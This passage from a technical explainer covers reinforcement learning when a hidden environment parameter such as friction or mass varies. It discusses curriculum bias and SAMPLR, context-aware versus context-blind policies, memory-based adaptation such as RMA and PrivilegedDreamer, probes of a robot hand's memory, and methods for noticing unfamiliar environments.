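where $P(h \mid c)$ is the probability of that history in context $c$, and $V_c^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected return still to come in that context. The curriculum changes only $p(c)$. If just one context could have produced the history, the sum has a single term and the change makes no difference to the best action. A skewed curriculum is therefore harmless for contexts that the agent can identify in time, provided that it still includes every context that occurs in deployment.

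Partial clues do not remove the bias. Suppose clear skies are half as common over wet ground as over dry. With the true odds, the ground under a clear sky is wet about 5% of the time, so the robot should go fast. If half of training is on wet ground, that figure rises to a third, and the robot learns to go slow under clear skies.

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden parameter at its real frequency and let the curriculum choose everything else. In one test, an agent had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of levels and earned a reward of 3, while the banana was correct in the rest and earned 10. The agent couldn't tell which was correct, so the best policy was to always eat the banana, which averaged 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. An agent that knew the correct fruit would average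 5.1.

Domain randomization levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, because the agent had trouble learning to get through the rooms. Robust replay, which selects levels by estimated regret, did even worse. Its curriculum kept changing the proportion of apple and banana levels, so the better choice kept switching. A version of replay that kept apples and bananas at their real odds still made the rooms gradually harder, and its agent could solve more complex layouts.

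This correction has a drawback when the agent needs practice with the rare condition itself. If 90% of training takes place on dry ground, the robot seldom practises recovering from a skid. The same paper therefore introduces SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the curriculum choose rare conditions but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed level:

1. The agent chooses an action from what it observes in the level, which may contain far more ice than usual.
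2. A second simulator copies the physical state, then redraws the hidden ice. The probabilities combine the real frequency of ice with the evidence from the episode so far.
3. The program carries out the action in the second simulator, and the agent learns from the reward and next state there.

In the example of wet and dry ground, a robot that has no evidence yet would learn from a second simulator that is dry 90% of the time, even if the curriculum chose a wet level. Going fast would therefore earn the correct average of 7 in these updates. Once the robot has skidded, the second simulator would be wet too, and the robot would learn to recover. The curriculum can therefore include many skids without teaching the robot that skids are common.

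The proof that this works relies on the policy using the history. The policy can choose its action separately after each history, so if training maximizes the true expected return after every history it produces, the resulting policy is optimal for the real odds after each of those histories.

In the main experiment, agents learned to drive a simulated racing car on tracks with black ice. They could not see the ice, and they could not brake or accelerate on it. In training, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs on copies of Formula One circuits.

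| Share of track with ice | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Replay with real ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simpler correction at the usual amount of ice and better when ice was common, with a statistically significant lead at 40% ice and above. Uncorrected replay did worst throughout. Rather than making drivers too cautious, it gave them less practice on ice than domain randomization did, probably because returns are higher on tracks without ice and estimated regret grows with returns. A curriculum can therefore bias an agent towards optimism as well as pessimism.

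SAMPLR requires a simulator that the program can reset to any state, and a designer who knows how common ice is in reality. The racing experiment also used the exact probabilities for the redrawn ice, which a program would have to estimate in a more complicated task. Even a perfect correction only brings the robot on the wet and dry ground back to an average of 7, and the robot needs to know the context to reach 9.5.

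### Policies with and without the context

Benjamins and colleagues measured the optimality gap with CARL, a library that adds adjustable features such as gravity and friction to familiar simulated tasks. They trained one context-blind agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths on a cart, and a separate agent for each length. The context-blind agent scored at least 30 points less on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Not knowing the pole length may explain only part of this difference, because the context-blind agent also had to learn 64 versions of the task with a single network.

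Comparing an agent that receives the context with one that doesn't avoids that problem, because both train on the same tasks. Researchers usually append the context to the observation. Benjamins and colleagues did this for a simulated walker in a fluid whose viscosity ranged from 1 to 2.5 times the default. The agents with the context learned faster and more reliably and reached a higher return. But in the test, performance dropped sharply for every agent except one that received viscosity alone. It dropped even for an agent that received viscosity along with all the features that never changed, so irrelevant inputs can cancel some of the benefit.

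On a pendulum whose length ranged from 1 to 2.2 times the default, giving agents the context did not meaningfully change their average return. Agents with the context did better at some lengths they had not trained on, and the context-blind agent did much better at others. Some training runs failed altogether, which made the averages very uncertain.

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large benefits on the same pendulum task when they varied each parameter from 0.1 to 2 times its default. The returns below are averages over ten training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

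| Varied parameters | With the true context | Context-blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | −148 | −175 | 27 |
| Gravity | −280 | −355 | 75 |
| Length | −160 | −348 | 188 |
| Length and mass | −240 | −530 | 290 |

The wider range may explain much of the disagreement about length. A single policy can probably handle pendulums that differ by a factor of about two, but not by a factor of 20.

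Iannotta and colleagues also trained a robot arm to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In simulation, a policy that received the box's true mass and friction coefficients had an average return of −286, and a context-blind policy had −287, so this information barely helped. When the box's centre of mass varied too, the informed policy's return was −299 and the context-blind policy's was −381, with success rates of 95% and 68%. A plausible explanation is that a robot that sees a heavy box lagging behind can keep pushing, whereas a box with an off-centre mass turns as it moves, so the robot has to push it in a different place from the start.

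The real arm had no access to the true values, so Iannotta and colleagues trained networks to estimate the context from recent movements. They compared three ways of training these networks. For each method, they tested three separately trained policies in 60 trials each, using three surfaces and four boxes.

| Policy on the real arm | Success when mass and friction vary | Success when centre of mass also varies |
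|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 69% | 32% |
| Estimate trained to match the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Estimate trained to help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Estimate trained to increase the policy's return | 78% | 31% |

The estimates trained to help predict the next state were the most consistently useful. The 31% in the last row includes a training run that failed even in simulation, but the best policy trained with that row's method succeeded in 63% of trials, more than any other policy.

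With a varying centre of mass, the policy whose estimate was trained to match the true parameters had an average return of −570, against −541 for the context-blind policy. It also did worse in simulation, so the reality gap cannot be the only cause. A poor estimate can be worse than none if the policy relies on it. On the wet and dry ground, a robot that followed a sensor no better than a coin toss would average 6.45, but it could average 7 by ignoring the sensor.

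Training may have encouraged the agent to rely too much on the estimates. During training, the estimator could use stored movements from earlier episodes in the same context, so it had plenty of data from the first step. On the robot, it could use only movements from the current episode, so it started with almost no data. On the pendulum, estimators that needed more movements generally did slightly worse, which Iannotta and colleagues attribute to the same shortage.

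The context-blind policy in these experiments also had no memory, so some of the benefit may come from access to past movements rather than from a separate estimate of the context. Iannotta and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with recurrent policies, which can infer the context from memory. They tested only one learning algorithm and varied at most four parameters.

How a policy receives the context also matters. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid et al., 2024) uses Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on episodes generated by that model. If the designer appends the context to the observation, it enters the model only where the model processes observations. The generated episodes contain no new observations, so the policy has the context in them only if the model's internal state retains it.

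Prasanna and colleagues instead fed the context directly into the policy and into the parts of the model that predict the next state, the observations and the reward. This improved generalization on a cart-pole task and a simulated walker. Biedenkapp, who co-wrote the study, reports that this method worked better outside the training range than appending the context or using domain randomization. He calls appending the context "no silver bullet" because it suits some learning algorithms better than others and may require very different training settings. He also describes using a second network that takes the context and produces some or all of the policy's weights.

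Knowing one part of the context can also help an agent work out something else about its environment. Prasanna and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that measures its own speed. If it accelerates slowly, its load may be heavy or its wheels may be slipping. A robot that knows the weight of its load can tell which, and can reduce the torque if its wheels are slipping.

An agent benefits most from knowing the context when it can't correct itself along the way. Askianakis and Artemov trained a simulated gripper that gets a single view of the scene before it grasps, so it has little chance to discover how slippery or heavy an object is. They therefore gave the policy the values of friction, mass, gravity, bounciness and damping. These values were exact in their simulator, but a real gripper in orbit would have to get them from measurements or mission data.

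A context-aware policy might also need fewer simulated environments. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, trained policies in a single context and used the equations of motion to estimate what would have happened in nearby ones. For example, if a push gives a 1 kg puck a speed of 1 metre per second, the slope of the equation at 1 kg predicts speeds of 0.9 for 1.1 kg and 0.8 for 1.2 kg. The correct speeds are 0.909 and 0.833, so doubling the change in mass makes the error almost four times as large. Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in predicted returns likewise grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. Their method assumes that the agent observes the context fully and that the physics changes smoothly with the context. The second assumption may not hold when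 a foot starts to slip.

### What operators cannot inspect

Context-blindness also makes a robot harder to supervise. Suppose a context-blind robot walks slowly across a dry floor. Its training may have included too much wet ground, or a reflection may have triggered the movements it learned for wet ground. The network outputs only motor commands, so an engineer can't easily tell which explanation is right. If a separate module reported a friction coefficient of 0.2 and the engineer measured 0.7, the engineer could trace the fault to the estimate.

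An explicit estimate of an environment parameter can also warn an operator that the robot is outside the conditions it trained on. In the simulated pushing task, the friction between box and table ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so an operator could have the robot stop whenever its friction estimate left that range. A context-blind policy provides no such estimate, and it outputs an action even for observations unlike any in its training, so the operator may not notice a problem until the robot fails.

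Engineers can monitor the robot without changing its policy, for instance by comparing its movements with a simulator's predictions. An explicit estimate of a property such as friction doesn't guarantee a warning when conditions are unfamiliar. A network trained only on friction between 0.2 and 0.8 was never trained to output 0.05, so it might output 0.25 on ice. Missing physics can also distort the estimate while leaving it within the training range, just as backlash made the fitted puck in an earlier example appear to slide less far.

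Gu and colleagues call a policy with a separate context estimator a "grey box", since an engineer can examine the estimate even if the rest of the network remains opaque. How much the engineer can learn from the estimate depends on how it was trained. In the experiments with the real arm, estimates that matched named parameters were the easiest to interpret, but policies using them barely outperformed the context-blind policy. The most consistently useful estimates were four or five numbers with no assigned meaning. An estimate that keeps only what the policy needs may also be identical for water and oil, if the robot should go slow on both. The robot can then cross the floor safely, but the operator can't tell from the estimate which liquid was spilled.

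## Can the agent work out its environment while it acts?

A policy that isn't given the context can still learn about it by acting. Suppose the robot on the wet or dry ground can begin with one careful step, which reveals the surface but lowers its reward by 0.5. It then goes fast if the ground is dry and slow if it is wet, so its average reward is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, compared with 7 for going fast without the test. The test is worthwhile as long as it lowers the reward by less than 2.5. If the ground is wet only 1% of the time, knowing the surface raises the average reward by only 0.25, so the robot does better on average by skipping the test.

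The robot must remember the result, because the two surfaces look the same again after the step. It may also need several observations, since evidence is rarely so clear. Suppose instead that each step slips with probability 0.6 on wet ground and 0.1 on dry ground. If $h$ is the history of the episode so far, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each context:

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{p(c)\,P(h \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,P(h \mid c')}$$

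One slip raises the probability of wet ground from 10% to 40%, and a second raises it to 80%. A first step without a slip lowers it from 10% to about 5%. Going slow is better whenever this probability is above about 14%, so one slip changes the best action. A test step that lowers the reward by 0.5 and shows only whether the agent slips gives an average reward of 7.64, still better than 7.

### Why a hidden context calls for memory

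A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next. Domain randomization with a context-blind policy is one example, because the agent cannot see the context.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that an agent can face the same difficulty even when its observations contain the context. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. Each zoo has a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure. The robot can also look through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time. It trains on only a few maps and learns to read them all perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. But it can't read new maps as reliably, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better in new zoos by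 looking through the windows.

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is something the agent has not learned. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the training environments revealed, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability that a decision process $\mathcal{M}$ is the true one. At the start of each episode, an imaginary program draws one $\mathcal{M}$ from this distribution and keeps it until the end, without telling the agent which it drew. If the probabilities assumed before training were right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return after deployment:

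$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\,\right]$$

The best policy for such a problem generally uses the history, because earlier events contain information about which $\mathcal{M}$ the agent is in. It may also take actions that would be wrong in every possible environment if the agent knew which one it was in. The careful step is such an action, since a robot that knew the surface would never give up 0.5 to test it.

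To demonstrate the problem, Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess the item of clothing in an image until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to always give the same answer for the same image, so when it guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated the mistake. Agents that switched to random guesses, or eliminated labels they had already tried, did better on new images, although all three kinds of agent did equally well in training.

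Suppose the label for a new image is "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with 0.3 and "dress" with 0.1. An agent that tries them in that order averages 0.5 wrong guesses. An agent that always answers "shirt" averages 8 if the episode ends after 20 guesses. The best policy without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and averages about 1.7 wrong guesses. Randomness partly makes up for the lack of memory, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same general-purpose randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

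A practical method called LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and combines them into one policy. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard agent got worse at new mazes during training and ended up performing worse than it had before training.

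Ghosh and colleagues suggest that domain randomization may generalize well partly because it also hides information from the agent during training. But the agent may lack different information on deployment. For example, it may have practiced inferring friction during training but need to infer backlash once deployed.

### Four designs

Designers can leave the inference to a network's memory or train part of the system specifically for it.

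| Design | What training provides | What the agent infers on deployment | Can an engineer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit estimation | True parameters, for the policy and for a separate estimator | The parameters, from recent steps | Yes, in physical units |
| Recurrent memory | Random environments, with no parameters given to the policy | Whatever improves its return, from the episode so far | Only with a further network trained to decode it |
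| Teacher and student | True parameters, which a network compresses into a short code | The code, from recent steps | Not directly |
| Learned model with an estimator | True parameters, as the correct answers for the estimator | The parameters, from the episode so far | Yes, in physical units |

#### Explicit estimation

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained a policy and an estimator in three stages:

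1. Train a "universal policy" that receives the true parameters, such as mass and friction, along with the state.
2. Run this policy in many simulators and train a second network to predict the parameters from the current state and a short history of states and actions.
3. Run the policy again with the predicted parameters in place of the true ones, add these recordings to the training data, and retrain the second network. Repeat this stage three to five times.

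Without the third stage, the combined system did much worse than the policy did with the true parameters. The estimator had been trained only on movements the policy made when given those parameters. If it underestimates the mass of a box, the policy pushes too gently, which produces movements that weren't in the estimator's training data, and the next estimate may be worse. The third stage trains the estimator on the movements that follow from its own errors, so that it can recover from them.

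Yu and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and an arm that throws a block. After the third stage, it performed nearly as well as the policy given the true parameters. In environments outside the training range, it did better than that policy. A plausible explanation is that the policy had never received such parameters as inputs, while the estimator tended to supply values like those used in training, which led to better actions even when the estimates were physically wrong.

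#### Recurrent memory

A recurrent network can learn to identify its environment without explicitly estimating the environment's properties, which is called implicit system identification. Training rewards the network only for doing the task, but if remembering how the last push went in a pushing task improves the next one, the learning algorithm reinforces the use of that memory. Peng and colleagues' most successful puck-pushing policy worked this way.

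Siekmann and colleagues tested what such a network stores by recording the memory of their walking policies in simulation and training a second network, a decoder, to recover the physical parameters from it. The decoder estimated the position of the pelvis's centre of mass along the front-to-back axis with an average error of 1.77 mm for policies trained with randomization and 2.99 mm for policies trained without it. For most other parameters, randomization made no difference to what the decoder could recover.

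Siekmann and colleagues suggest that a single gait could work across the range of joint masses and damping, but not across the very wide range they used for the centre of mass. If so, the policy infers a parameter only when no single gait works across that parameter's range.

#### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses a teacher-student design, in which a network given the true environment parameters supplies training targets for a network that lacks them. In simulation, an encoder network compresses 17 numbers describing the environment, including friction and payload, into 8. The policy receives these 8 numbers along with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the 8 numbers come to represent differences that matter for walking.

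The real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so another network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the 8 numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. As in Yu's third stage, training includes the movements that result from the module's own poor predictions. On the robot, the module updates its prediction 10 times per second, while the policy chooses an action 100 times per second. These separate rates let a cheap robot with little computing power run both.

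Compression avoids a problem with explicit estimates. If a heavy payload and weak motors slow the legs in the same way, the cause can't be identified from the leg movements alone. An explicit estimator has to guess, but a compressed code can represent both causes the same way, which is good enough if both call for the same correction. Kumar and colleagues note that the code doesn't have to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action.

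Their robot, a 12 kg Unitree A1, walked on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a pile of dirt without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials down the stairs of a hiking trail and in 80% across piles of cement and pebbles. It had not trained on stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. These results are for the complete system, which also trained on uneven terrain with rewards for smooth, efficient movement. According to Kumar and colleagues, this training was enough for concrete and wooden floors, and the adaptation module let the robot walk on the harder surfaces.

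They also tried feeding the history directly to a single policy, without a separate module. It walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation. This is not strong evidence against memory in general, since Siekmann's recurrent policies walked reliably on a real two-legged robot.

#### PrivilegedDreamer

*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) extends DreamerV2, a version of the model-learning algorithm Dreamer. DreamerV2's model already has a memory, and PrivilegedDreamer adds a separate recurrent network that estimates the hidden parameters from the episode so far. The model takes this estimate as input and makes its own prediction of the parameters, which goes to the policy and to the network that predicts returns. The true parameters serve only as training targets for the estimate and the prediction.

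Byrd and colleagues compared several methods on five simulated tasks, with three training runs of 2 million steps each. SAC, in the last column, is a standard algorithm that does not learn a model.

| Task | PrivilegedDreamer | DreamerV2 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running with variable friction | 766 | 716 | 475 |
| Swinging up a pendulum of variable mass | 563 | 289 | 455 |
| Throwing a ball of variable mass | 789 | 706 | 946 |
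| Sorting objects by mass | 555 | 168 | 75 |
| Moving a point with variable motor strength | 670 | 488 | 393 |
| Mean | 669 | 473 | 469 |

The largest gain came in the sorting task, where a robot arm had to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right. No single way of acting could suit every object, because the object's hidden mass determined where it had to go. The pendulum results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. SAC did best at throwing, which leaves only a few steps to estimate the ball's mass before release. Byrd and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model accumulate when it has to predict the whole flight.

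PrivilegedDreamer's estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps. Without the separate estimator, the system needed over 500 steps in some cases and settled on wrong values in others. A version that read the parameters from DreamerV2's existing memory and passed them to the policy averaged 473, no better than DreamerV2. The separate estimator therefore seems to have mattered, at least in simulation and with this algorithm. Rapid Motor Adaptation averaged 369 in the same experiment, but Byrd and colleagues think it would have been more competitive with more than 2 million training steps.

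### Testing whether a robot hand adapts

A policy with memory might use it for something other than identifying its environment. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI) tested whether the policy identifies its environment by interfering with both partway through an episode. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the whole cube 50 times. The first flip took longest, then the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds, and failures became less common.

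OpenAI calculated these times only from trials that reached 50 flips. Trials in difficult environments tended to end early, so if shorter trials had been included, more of the later flips would have come from easy environments, and the average time would have improved even if no policy had adapted.

Because each trial began with the cube in a random position, the policy may have improved by finding a better grip rather than by learning about its environment. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI made one of three changes after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

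- **Wiping the memory.** The cube, the hand and the physics stayed the same, but the next flip took much longer, and later flips sped up again. The increase was much smaller than the delay at the start of the trial, so a better grip probably explains part of the initial improvement. The policy hardly ever failed after losing its memory.
- **Redrawing the physics.** The memory stayed intact, but all the random parameters changed. Flips slowed down and then recovered. Failures were more common than after a memory wipe, probably because the policy kept using movements that suited the old physics.
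- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually became less common. The policy never quite did as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start, and even in those trials it never matched an undamaged hand.

The memory wipe is the clearest evidence that the policy uses its memory, because nothing else changed. The joint test is harder to interpret. OpenAI suggests that the remaining difference may arise because the policy had become less able to change what it had stored, or because it had less time to learn about the damage, since trials that began with a broken joint had a head start of at least ten flips.

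#### Reading the memory

OpenAI also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether a parameter was above or below its average. The network's accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode. It soon rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for the cube's mass. The policy that turned a plain block stored more information about mass, perhaps because it tossed the block, whereas the Rubik's cube policy moved the cube more deliberately.

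In a finer test, the program divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal parts and predicted which part contained the true size. A random guess has an uncertainty of 3 bits. Within 5 seconds the uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely answers to four, and then levelled off at about 2 bits.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* interprets this as the policy storing only what it needs to act optimally. But a small decoder may miss information that the policy can use, so the measurement doesn't settle the question. Successfully decoding a parameter also doesn't prove that the policy uses it. Siekmann's decoder could recover most parameters as well from policies trained without randomization as from those trained with it, even though training without randomization gave the policies no reason to learn about variation.

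With block-turning policies, decoding accuracy rose with the amount of randomization, from 68% for the narrowest training ranges to 83% for the widest. This fits the idea that policies trained on more varied environments learn to identify the one they are in. But these are the same policies as in the earlier transfer tests, where those with wider ranges also trained for longer, so the longer training may explain some of the increase.

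All these measurements come from simulation. On the real hand, OpenAI noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after it had been stuck on one face for a while. In the second case, the policy's memory might have lost information about flips because the cube had barely moved for several seconds. OpenAI did not measure how often either happened.

### When the state already reveals the context

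If estimating the context helps only a little, the estimator may be poor, or the current state may already contain the information. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) introduces predictive headroom, a measure of how much knowing the context would improve a prediction of the next state from the current state and action.

Suppose a steady wind pushes an agent one cell left or right at every step, with each direction equally likely. In the middle of a corridor, where both directions are still equally likely, knowing the wind raises the probability given to the correct next cell from a half to 1, a gain of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). After many steps, the agent is pressed against the left wall. Only a left wind would have brought it there, so the agent can infer the wind from its position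 and gains no information from being told.

The general formula is

$$\text{Headroom} = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s,a) \sim d}\left[\, D_{KL}\left(p^c(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\Vert\,\bar{p}_d(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of contexts, states and actions that occur when the agent acts, and $p^c$ is the prediction made with knowledge of the context. The term $\bar{p}_d$ averages the predictions for all contexts, giving more weight to contexts that often lead to the given state and action.

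Smirnov and colleagues calculated the value of the context in three ways for three simulated environments. In one, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small grid. In another, actions fail with a hidden probability. In the third, one of four hidden corners attracts a moving point.

| Value of knowing the context, in nats | Wind | Failing actions | Attracting corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed set of states and actions | 0.871 | 0.062 | 1.006 |
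| At visited states, ignoring what they reveal about the context | 0.620 | 0.059 | 1.006 |
| At visited states, using what they reveal (headroom) | 0.077 | 0.055 | 0.109 |

In the wind environment, knowing the wind makes the correct next state about 2.4 times as probable on average (0.871 nats), but only 1.08 times as probable at visited states (0.077 nats). Most of this reduction occurs because the agent's position already reveals how the wind has been blowing. A small part comes from time spent near walls, where the wind has less effect. In the environment with failing actions, headroom is low because the contexts differ little in any state.

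To check that information accumulates in the state, Smirnov and colleagues repeatedly moved the agent to a random position and direction without changing the wind. Headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411 nats with a reset every ten steps, and to 0.723 with one every two steps. For the moving point, headroom rose only from 0.112 to 0.143 when they reset the position alone, but to 0.473 when they also set the velocity to zero. Much of the evidence about the attracting corner was therefore in the point's velocity.

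A benchmark that randomizes physics doesn't necessarily test whether an agent can infer a context. If an agent with an estimator does no better than one without, the designer should check how much the estimator could have improved performance. Smirnov and colleagues recommend reporting this headroom alongside the randomized parameters. Widening the parameter ranges doesn't reliably increase it, since a stronger wind, for example, also pushes the agent to the wall sooner.

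The experiments used only agents that acted at random, with no trained policies and no comparison of returns. A trained agent visits other states, so its headroom may differ. The measure also covers only the next state. In a task like sorting objects by mass, the context determines the reward, so knowing it can be very useful even where it hardly affects the next movement.

### Before the evidence arrives, and after it goes out of date

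An agent can make a serious mistake before it has enough evidence to avoid it. Gu and colleagues point out that if the history is too short to identify the context, no later processing can recover the missing information. For example, an agent may need to observe a pole's first swings, rather than a single moment, to work out its mass. They suggest starting with a short history and lengthening it until the estimates are accurate enough. Developers choose this length during development, so it doesn't help a robot that falls before it has collected enough observations.

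A careful start helps, but if wet floors are rare enough, a robot trained for average return will not learn to start carefully, and it will score −20 on every wet floor. Memory cannot prevent this loss if the robot is already sliding by the time it can tell the floor is wet.

Evidence also goes out of date when the context changes during an episode. Suppose the robot assumes the ground stays the same throughout, and it has taken 20 steps without slipping. Its estimated probability of wet ground has fallen to about one in 100 million. If it now walks onto a wet patch, it has to slip ten times in a row before that estimate is high enough to make it slow down, whereas one slip would have been enough at the start of the episode.

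If the training program redraws the surface with a probability of 1% before each step, the robot can never become so certain, and after the same 20 steps, three slips in a row are enough. Kumar and colleagues likewise redrew parameters during episodes, with a probability of 0.4%. If this applies to each control step, a change comes every 2.5 seconds on average. Their half-second history has a similar benefit, because half a second after a change it contains no data from the old surface. A longer history gives better estimates on constant ground but takes longer to clear of old data. In simulation, the system of Yu and colleagues, which also uses a short history, coped with sudden changes.

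### Noticing an unfamiliar environment

An agent that infers its context by comparing the environments it knows can be confident and wrong. Suppose the robot has trained only on the wet and dry ground and walks onto ice, where it slips at every step. After ten steps, Bayes' rule gives odds of nearly 7 million to one in favour of wet ground over dry, even though ten steps on wet ground would all be slips only 0.6% of the time. The rule compares only the two known surfaces and gives no probability to a third.

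To detect the ice, the robot has to check whether even its best explanation fits its observations. It could raise an alarm after any ten slips in a row, but on a wet floor this has about a 90% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 steps. Requiring a longer run would reduce false alarms but delay the warning on real ice.

Goel and colleagues state this trade-off as two requirements for an agent that imitates an expert and may stop at any time. The agent must be complete, so it rarely stops in the training environment. It must also be sound, so until it stops in the new environment, it performs not much worse than the expert would have. Completeness is needed because an agent that always stops immediately is sound but useless.

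Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares policies instead of estimating the context. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. Find the policies in a given set that reproduce every action the expert took in the training recordings, and choose one of them to run.
2. Choose a small group of the others as validators, using recordings of the expert in the new environment that show the states but not the actions.
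3. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

For example, one policy might always brake 20 metres before a junction, while another brakes earlier if the wheels slip. Both policies fit recordings from dry roads equally well. On ice they brake at different points, and the car stops because its training does not determine which policy is right.

A small number of validators is enough. If 20 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution of policies, then by symmetry the chance that the challenger disagrees with the running policy before any of the validators do is at most 1 in 21. Goel and colleagues use a theorem on two-player games to extend this bound to every policy that fits the training recordings, including the expert's own. Twenty validators can therefore keep the average share of recordings with a late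 stop below 5%, regardless of episode length or the number of policies in the set. Halving the bounds on both unnecessary stops and excess cost takes about four times as many recordings from each of the two environments.

The guarantee covers any change in the dynamics, including physics the simulator never contained, but it requires recordings of an expert in the new environment. A company might have video of human drivers in a city where its car has never driven, but nobody has recordings of an expert for a robot that enters a collapsed building for the first time. The theory is also limited to agents that imitate an expert, so it doesn't cover policies trained by reward.

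The agent also has to be able to stop safely. Goel and colleagues count only the costs before the stop and give the example of a car that pulls over when the road turns icy. A two-legged robot in mid-stride can't simply halt, so its designer would have to give it a way to stop that also works on unfamiliar ground.
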